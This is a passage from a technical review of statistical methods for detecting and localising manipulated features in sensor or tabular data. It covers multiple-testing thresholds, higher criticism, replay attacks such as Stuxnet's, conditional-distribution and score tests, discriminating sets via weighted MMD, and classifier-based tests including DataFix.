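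Since each summary responds to different changes, it makes sense to use several. Testing the mean, the variance and the cumulative distribution of all 100 sensors takes 300 tests instead of 100, which only slightly raises the threshold, from 3.48 to 3.77 standard errors, and the smallest detectable shift, from 0.156 to 0.168. Each summary needs its own test, because averaging them into one score can hide a large change in one among small changes in the others. Barrabés and colleagues reached an F-1 score of only 0.307 with a single threshold on combined summaries.

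### Thresholds for many features

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) introduces the problem of testing many things at once with a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is delighted that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague replies that chance alone should have produced 12.5.

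Testing 10,000 untouched features at the 5% level would give about 500 false flags. If 40 of the 10,000 were manipulated and the tests find all of them, they will flag about 538 features, of which only about 7% were manipulated.

**Bonferroni correction.** The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted chance of any false flag by the number of tests. To keep that chance at or below 5% among 100 features, the owner tests each at 0.05%. This works even if the features are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For two samples of 1,000 rows, the thresholds are as follows.

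| Features | Level for each test | Threshold (standard errors) | Shift in mean needed (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.48 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 4.56 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 5.45 | 0.24 |

The threshold rises slowly with the number of features because the tails of a normal distribution fall off quickly. Going from 100 features to a million makes the smallest detectable shift only about one and a half times as large.

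Differences in rare categories can still require very large samples to detect. *Five Shades of Grey* (Gao, 2019) gives an example from genetics with a million markers. For one marker, 1% of the gene copies in the comparison group carry a certain variant, and the odds of carrying it are 1.2 times as high in the other group. A study would need about 165,000 people in total to have a 50% chance of flagging such a marker after a Bonferroni correction.

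**The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.** Bonferroni guards against even one false flag, which is stricter than many owners need. An engineer who is going to inspect 40 sensors may not mind if two turn out to be fine. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. It has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values of all d features from smallest to largest.
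2. Compare the k-th smallest with q × k/d, where q is the permitted share of false flags.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its limit, and flag the features with the k smallest p-values.

The table applies the procedure to invented p-values for ten features, with q set to 5%.

| k | p-value | Limit (0.05 × k/10) | At or below the limit? | Flag? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
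| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.050 | no | no |

The largest k that passes is 4, so the procedure flags four features, including the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit. A Bonferroni correction would compare every p-value with 0.005 and flag only one feature, while uncorrected tests would flag five.

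The procedure becomes more lenient as it finds more altered features. If it flags ten of the factory's 100 sensors, the weakest of them needs a p-value of at most 0.5%. That corresponds to 2.81 standard errors, or a shift of 0.13 instead of the 0.16 required by Bonferroni. If only one sensor has been altered, the procedure is about as strict as Bonferroni.

**Permutation thresholds.** Both corrections need accurate p-values far out in the tails, where the normal and chi-square formulas are least reliable. The analyst can instead split the pooled rows in different ways, as with the greenhouse readings. Large samples have too many splits to try them all, so the analyst tries a random selection, called *permutations*.

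Testing each feature separately takes more permutations than testing the dataset as a whole. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) can use 100 permutations because it tests a single distance between two whole datasets. With 100 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%, but a Bonferroni correction for 100 features lowers the threshold to 0.05%. Reaching that threshold takes at least 1,999 permutations, and 10,000 features would take about 200,000.

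A shortcut is to record only the largest standardised difference across all features in each permutation, then set the threshold at the level that only 5% of these maxima exceed. A thousand permutations give a reasonable estimate, whatever the number of features. Because each permutation moves whole rows between groups, it preserves the correlations between features. If two sensors always agree, they count almost as one, and the threshold is lower than Bonferroni's. Like the ordinary bootstrap, though, this method mixes rows from different dates, so it doesn't allow for natural drift.

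Two sets of gene measurements show how far the formulas can be off. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) compared two types of leukaemia across 3,571 genes and two types of lung cancer across 12,533, testing each gene for a difference in means. They expected the spread of the resulting scores to differ from the textbook distribution, so they subtracted the mean of all the scores from each one and divided by their standard deviation, as the statistician Bradley Efron had suggested. Even then, an overall test for a difference between the leukaemia types gave a p-value of about 0.00005 under the normal formula and about 0.01 when they shuffled the data.

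Efron's adjustment could also help an owner whose features have all drifted slightly, because it compares each feature's score with the other features' scores instead of with zero. But it depends on most features being untouched. If an attacker altered half of them, the altered features would widen the spread of the scores and so be harder to detect.

### Why naming the features takes a stronger signal

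Suppose a plant has 10,000 sensors and somebody has raised the readings of 40 of them by 2.5 standard errors each. About 12 of the altered sensors will score above 3, and about 13 of the 9,960 untouched ones will do so by chance. The owner will therefore find around 26 sensors above 3, and chance alone would produce at least that many less than 0.2% of the time.

The owner now has good reason to think that somebody has tampered with the sensors, but the list of 26 doesn't reliably show which ones. About half of the sensors on it are unaltered, and 28 of the 40 altered sensors are missing from it. Raising the threshold would remove the unaltered sensors from the list, but also most of the altered ones.

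Tukey proposed a formal version of this count, which he called *higher criticism*. Donoho and Jin extended it in their 2004 paper. For N tests and a significance level α, it is

HC(α) = √N × (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)),

which measures how far the number of significant tests exceeds the number expected by chance. For Tukey's psychologist it is −0.43, so the 11 significant results are slightly fewer than expected. Donoho and Jin compute it for every α up to some limit, such as one half, and take the largest value. The owner therefore doesn't have to know in advance whether the evidence lies in a few extreme scores or in many moderate ones.

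They then worked out how strong the shifts have to be for any test to succeed. In their model, most of the N scores come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fraction N^(−β) come from the same distribution with its mean raised to √(2r ln N). A larger β means fewer shifted features, and a larger r means stronger shifts. As N grows, detection becomes reliable if r is above a certain boundary and hopeless if r is below it. When β is between 1/2 and 3/4, the boundary is

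r = β − 1/2.

Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary, without requiring values for r or β. For the 10,000 sensors, 40 shifted features correspond to β = 0.60, so r must exceed 0.10. Since √(2 ln 10,000) is 4.29, the shift must exceed 4.29 × √0.10, or about 1.4 standard errors.

The boundary for identifying the shifted features is higher, at r = β, which is about 3.3 standard errors here. Detection can combine weak evidence from all 40 shifted sensors, but the owner has to identify each sensor from its own score, and the highest score among 10,000 untouched sensors is typically about 3.9. Jin and Ke (2014) show in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* that below r = β, even the best method makes about as many errors as there are shifted features, which is the number the owner would make by flagging nothing.

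The boundaries also depend on what counts as success. Gao calculated them for several goals, and the table below gives their values for 40 shifted features out of 10,000. The last column assumes two samples of 1,000 rows.

| Goal | Boundary for r | Shift (standard errors) | Shift (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect that something has shifted | β − 1/2 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| Name most shifted features, with few false flags | β | 3.3 | 0.15 |
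| Name most shifted features, with no false flags | 1 | 4.3 | 0.19 |
| Name every shifted feature, with few false flags | (√β + √(1 − β))² | 6.0 | 0.27 |
| Name exactly the shifted features | (1 + √(1 − β))² | 7.0 | 0.31 |

Gao proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reaches the boundaries for goals that allow a few false flags, and that the Bonferroni procedure reaches those for goals that allow none. No method that flags features by thresholding their scores can do better in the limit.

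These boundaries hold in the limit as the number of features grows, and 10,000 features are too few for them to be exact. With shifts of 1.4 standard errors, the 40 shifted sensors would add only about four to the 35 that score above 2.7 by chance, and the chance count itself varies by about six. Reliable detection would need shifts closer to 2.5 standard errors. With shifts of 3.3 standard errors, a threshold that keeps false flags to 5% of all flags would find only about 12 of the 40 shifted sensors. Finding 90% of them would take shifts of about 4.8 standard errors, or 0.22 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin acknowledge that close to the detection boundary the number of tests needed can be enormous.

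### The assumption of independent features

The calculations for the 10,000 sensors assume that the features are independent, which real features rarely are. Suppose the sensors came in 100 groups of 100, and all the sensors in a group always gave the same reading. Tests at the 5% level would still produce 500 false flags on average, but they would come in blocks of 100. The number of false flags would typically vary by about 220 from one comparison to the next, instead of 22, so an excess of a few dozen flags would not be evidence of manipulation.

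Donoho and Jin's review cites work by Hall and Jin showing that higher criticism can perform poorly when correlations are strong. The review states the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee for uncorrelated tests. Bonferroni remains valid under correlation but can be needlessly strict. Permuting whole rows gives a threshold that accounts for the correlations.

Hall and Jin found that correlations can also help, because an analyst who knows them, or can estimate them accurately, can transform the scores to make the shifted features stand out more. Jin and Ke show that the detection boundary stays the same for correlated features if the analyst knows how they are related and each is directly related to only a few others. But to identify the shifted features as well as possible, the analyst has to test related features together rather than one at a time.

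## Finding features whose own distribution looks normal

Comparing columns one at a time cannot find a manipulation that leaves each column's own distribution unchanged. An attacker can do this without knowing any statistics, by recording a sensor for a while and replaying the recording.

### Replayed and shuffled readings

Engineers call this a *replay attack*. In an abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, Bruno Sinopoli of Carnegie Mellon University compared it to intruders recording a security video and replaying it during a break-in. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) notes that the attacker does not need detailed knowledge of the system.

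The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed an early version that took over the controllers for the plant's valves and pressure sensors. This version recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and repeated them in a loop during the attack, so operators in the control room saw normal readings.

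Suppose the intruder uses the same attack in the greenhouse, replaying the south thermometer's Monday readings of 19, 21, 24, 26, 23 and 19 on Tuesday. The thermometer's mean (22.0), variance and histogram are then the same on both days. But on Monday it read one degree above the north thermometer in every row, while on Tuesday the gaps are 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 1.

With more data, a test can pick up such a change easily. Take two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.8 and 1,000 rows in each sample, and suppose that somebody shuffles one column of the query. The column still contains exactly the same values, but its correlation with the other feature falls to about zero. The usual test first transforms each correlation r to

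z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

because the chance variation of z(r) hardly depends on r. Its standard error in a sample of n rows is about 1/√(n − 3). The reference gives z(0.8) = 1.10, the query gives about 0, and the standard error of the difference is √(2/997), or 0.045. The correlation has therefore moved by about 24 standard errors.

A factory with 100 sensors has 4,950 pairs of sensors, and a Bonferroni correction for that many tests sets the threshold at about 4.4 standard errors. At that threshold, the owner would still have a 50% chance of noticing that a correlation of only 0.2 had disappeared.

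Shuffling is easier to detect than many real replays. In the greenhouse, the replayed readings still have a correlation of 0.94 with the north thermometer, because the temperature rose and fell in a similar way on both days. A recording that stays in step with the daily cycle keeps the correlation due to that cycle and loses only the correlation between smaller changes, such as the drop in temperature when a cloud passes over both thermometers. An analyst can look for this loss by subtracting the usual value for the time of day from each reading before comparing the samples.

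### Testing each feature given the others

Checking correlations pair by pair can miss a strong relationship that is spread over many features. If one feature is the sum of 24 independent ones with equal variances, its correlation with each is only about 0.2, but together they determine it completely. Correlation also measures only straight-line relationships.

A more general approach is to compare conditional distributions, checking whether each feature has the same distribution as in the reference, given all the other features in the row. Researchers had already used this idea to look for faults. *Learning a Common Substructure of Multiple Graphical Gaussian Models* (2012) scores each variable by the difference between its conditional distributions in two datasets, and *Anomaly Detection and Localisation using Mixed Graphical Models* (2016) monitors the conditional distribution of each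 variable, whether numerical or categorical. Kulinski and colleagues applied it to detecting changes made by an attacker who tries to stay hidden.

Kulinski and colleagues assume an attacker who can see and control only some of the sensors. The attacker therefore cannot make the false readings vary with those of the other sensors, and the best remaining option is to imitate the controlled sensors' own distribution. They simulate this attack by shuffling the controlled sensors' columns.

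For each feature j, they test two hypotheses. Here x_−j means the values of every feature except j.

- Null hypothesis: q(x_j | x_−j) = p(x_j | x_−j) for all values of x_−j.
- Alternative: the two conditional distributions differ for at least one value of x_−j.

To turn this into a number, they define the *expected conditional distance*,

ECD_j = average over x_−j of φ(p(x_j | x_−j), q(x_j | x_−j)),

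where φ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. In their experiments they averaged over 30 rows from each sample.

The averaging matters because the difference between the samples depends on the partner's value. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, if both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the feature's mean is 0 in both samples when the partner is at 0. Its standard deviation is 0.6 in the reference and 1 in the shuffled query, which gives a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.12. When the partner is at 1, the mean is 0.8 in the reference but still 0 in the query, and the distance is 0.42.

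The conditional distributions themselves have to come from the data. One way is to use nearest neighbours:

1. Choose a row and ignore its value for feature j.
2. Find the k rows of the reference that are closest to it on the remaining features, and do the same in the query.
3. Compare the two sets of values of feature j, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, but it works badly with many features, because even the nearest rows are then far from the chosen row and give little information about its conditions.

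The other way is to fit a model of the joint distribution to each sample. With a multivariate normal distribution, the conditional distributions follow from a formula. If m is the vector of means and Λ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, feature j given the others is normal with

mean = m_j − (1/Λ_jj) × Σ_{k≠j} Λ_jk (x_k − m_k), variance = 1/Λ_jj.

This needs far less data than the nearest-neighbour method, but it can mislead if the real distribution is very different from a normal one.

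### One gradient for every feature

Comparing conditional distributions one feature at a time is slow, especially with neural network models, which can compute the joint density of a row but have no simple formula for the conditional densities. An analyst would have to evaluate the model at many values of x_j for every feature. Kulinski and colleagues avoid this with a short piece of calculus.

The joint density is the conditional density of feature j multiplied by the density of the rest, so

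log p(x) = log p(x_j | x_−j) + log p(x_−j).

The last term does not contain x_j. Its derivative with respect to x_j is therefore zero, which leaves

∂ log p(x)/∂x_j = ∂ log p(x_j | x_−j)/∂x_j.

The left-hand side is entry j of the gradient of log p(x), which statisticians call the *score*. The score therefore contains the slope of every feature's conditional log density. For a neural network, computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, as in a training step.

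The test statistic for feature j is the average squared difference between the slopes under the two fitted models, p̂ and q̂:

T_j = average over x of (∂ log p̂(x)/∂x_j − ∂ log q̂(x)/∂x_j)²,

where x runs over rows from both samples. If a feature's conditional distribution is the same in both, the slopes agree and T_j is zero. The converse also holds for smooth densities that are positive everywhere. Equal slopes mean that the log densities differ at most by a constant, and since each density must integrate to 1, that constant is zero.

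For normal distributions the gradient is −Λ(x − m), so a single matrix multiplication gives the slopes for all features.

### How well the tests work in simulation

Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors. They arranged the dependence between them in four ways:

- complete: every sensor depends directly on every other
- cycle: each sensor depends directly on its two neighbours in a ring
- grid: sensors depend directly on the adjacent ones in a 5 × 5 square
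- random: each pair has a 10% chance of a direct link.

The individual sensors had U-shaped distributions, with most values near the two extremes, so the normal model had no unfair advantage.

They controlled the difficulty through *mutual information*, which measures how much one can learn about a sensor's value from the others and is zero when the sensor is independent of them. They adjusted the links so that the middle sensor's mutual information with the rest was 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01. For normally distributed variables and natural logarithms, the other sensors then explain about 33%, 18%, 10% and 2% of the middle sensor's variance.

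In half the trials they shuffled one sensor's readings. The test had to detect a change, using a Bonferroni correction over the 25 sensors, and then select the sensor with the largest statistic. An answer counted as correct only if both steps succeeded. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four arrangements.

| Mutual information | Score, normal model | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, normal model | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, nearest neighbours | One column at a time |
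| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.58 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| Seconds per test | 0.044 | 1.408 | 2.246 | 0.200 |

A peer reviewer of the paper by Kulinski and colleagues asked why the column-by-column test did so badly. The attack shuffles values within a column, which doesn't change that column's distribution, so the test had nothing to find and its few alarms were due to chance.

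The score test did best until the sensors were almost unrelated. At a mutual information of 0.01, it missed 87% of the attacks. The nearest-neighbour test found more of them, but fewer than half of its detections were correct. Knowing which sensor to suspect helped when mutual information was intermediate. When Kulinski and colleagues tested only one chosen sensor, recall rose from 0.55 to 0.88 at a mutual information of 0.05, but it was still only about 0.2 at 0.01.

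No test could do much better as the mutual information approached zero, because shuffling the readings of a sensor that is independent of the others does not change the joint distribution.

In another experiment, the attacker controlled three sensors and shuffled their readings together, which kept the relations among the three intact. Kulinski and colleagues set the number of compromised sensors to three in advance, so the score test flagged the three with the largest statistics.

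| Arrangement | Mutual information | Detecting an attack, precision / recall | Naming the sensors, precision / recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.2 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Complete | 0.01 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Cycle | 0.2 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.74 / 0.81 |
| Cycle | 0.01 | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Grid | 0.2 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.74 / 0.81 |
| Grid | 0.01 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.53 / 0.50 |
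| Random | 0.2 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.44 / 0.50 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.45 / 0.44 |

At 0.2 the test detected every attack but identified only half to four-fifths of the altered sensors. This is still much better than picking three sensors at random, which would be right 12% of the time. The random arrangement was probably hardest because its links are uneven. A sensor there has about an 8% chance of having no links, which would make it impossible to tell that its readings had been shuffled.

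Identifying the altered sensors also became harder as their number grew, because fewer unaltered sensors remained to check them against. In the cycle at 0.2, precision fell from 0.82 with two altered sensors to 0.61 with five, and recall fell from 0.88 to 0.74.

One reviewer also asked whether the method controls the false discovery rate. The experiments do not settle this, because the test always names a fixed number of sensors. Another reviewer pointed out that flexible neural models need many rows to estimate a density well, which could make the test less sensitive in small samples. A more serious problem is that natural drift overwhelmed the test on real data, as described earlier.

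### When the altered feature has only one partner

It is hard to identify the manipulated feature with conditional tests because manipulating one feature can also change the conditional distributions of features related to it. If someone shuffles the south thermometer's readings, for example, the north and south thermometers no longer predict each other, so both conditional distributions change even though only one thermometer's readings were manipulated.

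With only two features, a method that ignores the order of the rows cannot tell which one was shuffled, because any shuffle of one column produces the same rows as some shuffle of the other. Take the rows (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Rearranging the first column as 2, 3, 1 gives (2, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3). Rearranging the second column as 3, 1, 2 instead gives (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2), which are the same rows in a different order. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the score statistic is 4.9 for both features.

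A third feature can show which of two correlated features was manipulated. Suppose that features A, B and C have correlations of 0.8 with one another, and somebody shuffles A. A's correlations with B and C fall to about zero, while the correlation between B and C stays at 0.8, which points to A as the manipulated feature.

| Pair | Correlation in reference | Correlation in query |
| --- | --- | --- |
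| A and B | 0.8 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

B and C still move together, so A changed. A change in B alone would not explain why A and C no longer move together. The score statistics support this, since in very large samples they are 8.5 for A and 2.4 for each of B and C.

The time of each reading can be the third feature. If temperature normally peaks in the early afternoon, a thermometer whose readings no longer peak then is probably the manipulated one.

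In this example, a significance test would flag the untouched features B and C as well as A. With 1,000 rows per sample, chance alone would give statistics of a few hundredths, so 2.4 is overwhelming evidence that the conditional distributions of B and C have changed. They have changed because A no longer helps to predict them. Kulinski and colleagues rank the features and take the top few instead of flagging every significant one, so they must decide beforehand how many to name.

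To find altered features whose own distributions look normal, Hara and colleagues also compare features in pairs. They build a table with a row and a column for every feature. Each entry measures how much the joint distribution of two features differs between the samples, and the diagonal entries compare the features one at a time. To compare a pair, they combine the two features into a single number, x_i cos θ + x_j sin θ, compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the samples, and average it over many random angles θ. They then search for the group of k features whose entries have the smallest total, and treat the features outside it as altered.

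In the example with k = 2, the group B and C has a total near zero, while any group that contains A has a large one. The method therefore doesn't flag untouched features just because they were paired with a manipulated one. But the analyst has to supply k, and the method cannot find a change that leaves the distribution of every pair of features the same. For example, suppose two columns record independent fair coin tosses and a third records whether they matched. Each pair of columns looks independent both before and after somebody shuffles the third column, even though that column no longer shows which tosses matched.

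### When the attacker controls most of the features

The argument from B and C works because the honest features outnumber the false one. Suppose an attacker replays 13 of 25 sensors from the same recording, keeping them in step with one another. The relations within the 13 replayed sensors and within the 12 honest ones stay intact, and only the relations between the two groups are broken. Removing either group leaves sensors that match the reference. The formal task is to find the smallest set to remove, so its correct answer would be the 12 honest sensors. Barrabés and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that untouched features outnumber altered ones.

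An attacker who replays the readings of every sensor together preserves the relations between them. *Chaotic Masking Protocol for Secure Communication and Attack Detection in Remote Estimation* (2024) proves a version of this for a control system in steady state. Its detector compares the sensor readings with a plant model's predictions, and the difference stays at exactly zero under a complete replay. Kulinski and colleagues also warn that an attacker who makes coordinated changes to several correlated sensors may defeat their test.

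A short loop like the one in Stuxnet can still be detected because it repeats the same sequence of values. Real sensors with some random noise almost never produce exactly the same sequence twice, so it is worth searching the query for long runs that also occur elsewhere in it or in the reference.

### Naming the culprit or naming everything involved

The two-feature example is a problem for the definition of the task as well as for the methods. Removing either feature makes the other match the reference, so the task has two equally small answers. Hara and colleagues assume such cases do not arise and call the problem ill-posed when they do.

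Mitsuzawa and colleagues object that the difference lies in how the two features vary together, so a good definition should name both. Hara and colleagues' definition does not allow this answer, because it requires the samples to differ again when any named feature is added back to the unnamed ones. Here, each feature on its own has the same distribution in both samples.

Mitsuzawa and colleagues therefore define a *discriminating set*. A group of features U is redundant if it meets two conditions:

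- U has the same joint distribution in both samples.
- In each sample, U is independent of all the other features.

The discriminating set contains the features left after removing the largest redundant group. Mitsuzawa and colleagues prove that exactly one such set always exists, and that it is empty only when the two distributions are identical.

The requirement of independence makes this set much larger than the smallest set in many practical cases.

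| Change | Smallest set | Discriminating set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody shifts one of two independent features | the shifted feature | the shifted feature |
| Somebody shuffles one of two correlated features | either one | both |
| Somebody shuffles A, when A, B and C are correlated | A | A, B and C |
| The south thermometer reads five degrees low | the south thermometer | all three greenhouse instruments |

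In the last case, nothing is wrong with the north thermometer or the hygrometer. They belong to the discriminating set only because their readings depend on the same weather as the south thermometer's. In a hospital database, a false age column could add most of the other columns to the set, because age is related to nearly everything.

### One weight for each feature

To find the discriminating set, Mitsuzawa and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, the distance mentioned earlier that compares the similarity of rows within and between samples. If k(x, y) is the similarity of two rows,

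MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are different rows of the reference and y and y′ are different rows of the query. Their measure of similarity has a weight a_i for each of the d features:

k(x, y) = exp(−(1/d) × Σ_i a_i² (x_i − y_i)² / s_i²).

The constant s_i puts feature i on the same scale as the other features. A feature with a large weight strongly affects k, and one with a weight of zero has no effect.

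MMD can find a broken relationship between features even when each feature's own distribution is unchanged. Suppose somebody has shuffled the values of one of two correlated features. If only one of the two has a positive weight, k compares rows on that feature alone, and the MMD is zero because shuffling doesn't change a feature's distribution. The MMD is positive only when both weights are positive, so a search for the weights that best separate the samples has to select both features.

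This depends on the choice of k. *Variable Selection for Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Dey and Xie, 2023) shows that if k is a weighted sum of one similarity per feature, MMD² is a weighted sum of separate column comparisons, and the search picks the columns that differ most on their own. Squaring the sum adds products of two features, so the comparison also covers pairs. The exponential form above accounts for all the features together. In the paper's analysis, it also needs the fewest rows, but its best weights are harder to find.

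Their method selects a fixed number of features, which the analyst must choose. Mitsuzawa and colleagues try to let the data decide, in four steps:

1. Split each sample into a training half and a validation half.
2. On the training halves, find the weights that maximise the MMD² relative to its chance variation, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights. The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.
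3. Select the features whose weights stand clear of the rest, and repeat with penalties of different strengths.
4. On the validation halves, keep the penalties for which a permutation test on the selected features gives a p-value below 5%. Among these, choose the one with the largest MMD² relative to its chance variation.

A second version averages the weights over many penalties and ten random splits. It takes longer but needs less data. In one test, the distributions of two features had changed shape but kept the same mean and variance. This version reached an F-1 score of about 0.87 with 600 rows per sample, while the simpler version needed 1,200 to match that.

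The penalty also shrinks the weights of constant columns, such as a sensor that reads zero throughout both samples. Without the penalty, these weights stay at their starting values because they have no effect on the MMD. In an experiment with 18 constant columns and two altered ones, the altered columns did not stand out from the others until Mitsuzawa and colleagues added the penalty.

Mitsuzawa and colleagues also tested a change in correlation alone, using 20 features and 200 rows per sample. Two features were independent in one sample and identical to each other in the second. Both versions of their method found the two features. A competing method that compares one column at a time found neither, even though it was given the number of features to find. The change in correlation was extreme, though, and if an attacker shuffled a weakly correlated column, the manipulation would be much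 harder to detect.

### Which answer an investigator needs

An investigator deciding which instrument to open will usually want the smallest set. In the three-feature example, that set contains only A, whereas the discriminating set also includes two working sensors. If several sets tie for smallest, the investigator should inspect the features in all of them.

The discriminating set is safer when the attacker may control most of the features. In the example with 13 replayed sensors, the smallest set contains the 12 unaltered sensors and none of the replayed ones. If the sensors are all related, the discriminating set contains all 25. In general, it includes every altered feature unless the alteration left no trace in the data. It also suits a scientist who wants to know which variables are involved in a difference between two samples, whether or not anyone manipulated the data.

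The weighting method can return a much shorter list of features than the definition implies. Mitsuzawa and colleagues applied it to a simulated water network with 33 pressure sensors, comparing the week before a pipe began to leak with the week after. Pressures across a network depend on one another, so the definition, read strictly, would probably include most of the sensors. The method selected five and gave by far the largest weight to one close to the leak. A short list is convenient for a repair crew, but an investigator cannot assume that the sensors missing from it were unaffected.

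## Training a classifier to tell the two samples apart

A classifier can learn from the data which differences matter, whereas a kernel or a normal model requires the analyst to decide in advance how to compare rows. The analyst labels every reference row 0 and every query row 1, trains the classifier to predict the label from the features, and tests it on held-out rows. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance, so accuracy clearly above 50% is evidence of a difference.

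Lopez-Paz and Oquab's *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Friedman and works out how accurate the classifier must be to show that the samples differ. If the two samples are the same size and come from the same distribution, accuracy on n held-out rows varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 1/(2√n). For 400 rows the standard error is 0.025, so a test at the 5% level needs an accuracy of at least 54.1%. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the paper's formula gives the test a 64% chance of detecting the difference with 400 held-out rows and a 94% chance with 1,000.

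Holding out rows for testing leaves fewer for training, and *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers such tests unsuitable for small datasets for this reason. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, avoid the split by using a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees whose votes are combined to classify each row. Each tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions about single features, such as whether the south thermometer reads below 18. Each tree trains on a random draw that leaves out about a third of the rows, so every row can test the trees that didn't train on it. To find the threshold, Hediger and colleagues shuffle the labels many times and retrain the forest each time.

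A forest also gives each feature an *importance* score, which is a first step towards finding which features changed. Hediger and colleagues drew two samples of 300 rows with five features. The only difference was that the last two features had a correlation of 0.8 in one of the samples. The test detected this difference (p = 0.0099), and those two features had the highest importance. In their other simulations, forests were very good at detecting changes in individual features, even when only a few had changed, but kernel tests such as maximum mean discrepancy were better at detecting changes in the dependence between features.

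### From accuracy to a distance

Plain accuracy is misleading when the samples differ in size. With 900 reference rows and 100 query rows, a classifier that labels every row "reference" is right 90% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of reference rows labeled correctly (here 100%) and the share of query rows labeled correctly (here 0%), so this classifier scores 50%.

Balanced accuracy has a direct link to the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For the best possible classifier,

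total variation distance = 2 × (balanced accuracy − 0.5).

Suppose a sensor reads low, medium or high with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in the reference and 20%, 30% and 50% in the query. The total variation distance is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The best classifier labels low readings "reference" and high ones "query", and can label medium ones either way. If it labels them "reference", it classifies 80% of the reference rows and 50% of the query rows correctly. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.65, which is 0.15 above chance, and doubling that gives 0.3 again.

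A real classifier is usually worse than the best possible one, so the estimate tends to be too low. The estimate also depends on which features the classifier can combine. In the greenhouse example, a rule that labels rows with south readings below 18 "Tuesday" correctly classifies 10 of the 12 rows, while a rule that subtracts the north reading from the south one correctly classifies all 12.

### How DF-Locate works

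Barrabés and colleagues (2023) based a localisation method, DF-Locate, on this distance. It is one half of their DataFix system. The other half, DF-Correct, replaces the flagged values. DF-Locate repeats the following steps.

1. **Estimate the distance.** Divide the rows into five parts. Train a random forest on four of them, measure its balanced accuracy on the fifth, and convert this to a distance. Do this five times, with a different test part each time, and average the results to get D.
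2. **Score the features.** A group of rows in which a share s comes from the query has an *impurity* of 2s(1 − s), which is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a pure group. A question that divides an even mix into two groups of 80:20 and 20:80 lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.32. Credit each feature with the reductions from the questions that use it, and scale the scores to add up to 1.
3. **Remove the leading suspects.** Go down the list from the most important feature until the scores add up to at least τ × D, where τ is a fixed number. Remove the features reached so far, but only those that score above 1/d, the average score for d features.
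4. **Retrain** on the remaining features, starting again from step 1.
5. **Stop** when D is 0.02 or less, when half of the features are gone, or when step 3 removes nothing.
6. **Choose the final list.** Plot D against the number of features removed, smooth the curve, and find the bend where it levels off. Flag only the features removed before the bend.

The default value of τ in the published software, *DataFix*, is 0.1. Suppose 200 of 1,000 features are altered and each of them scores 0.004. If D is 1, the first round removes 25 features, because 25 × 0.004 is 0.1. If D were 0.2, it would remove only 5 features with the same scores. The method therefore removes fewer features per round when little difference remains and a mistake is more likely. When Barrabés and colleagues tried values of τ above 0.1 on one dataset, the method needed fewer rounds but removed some unaltered features.

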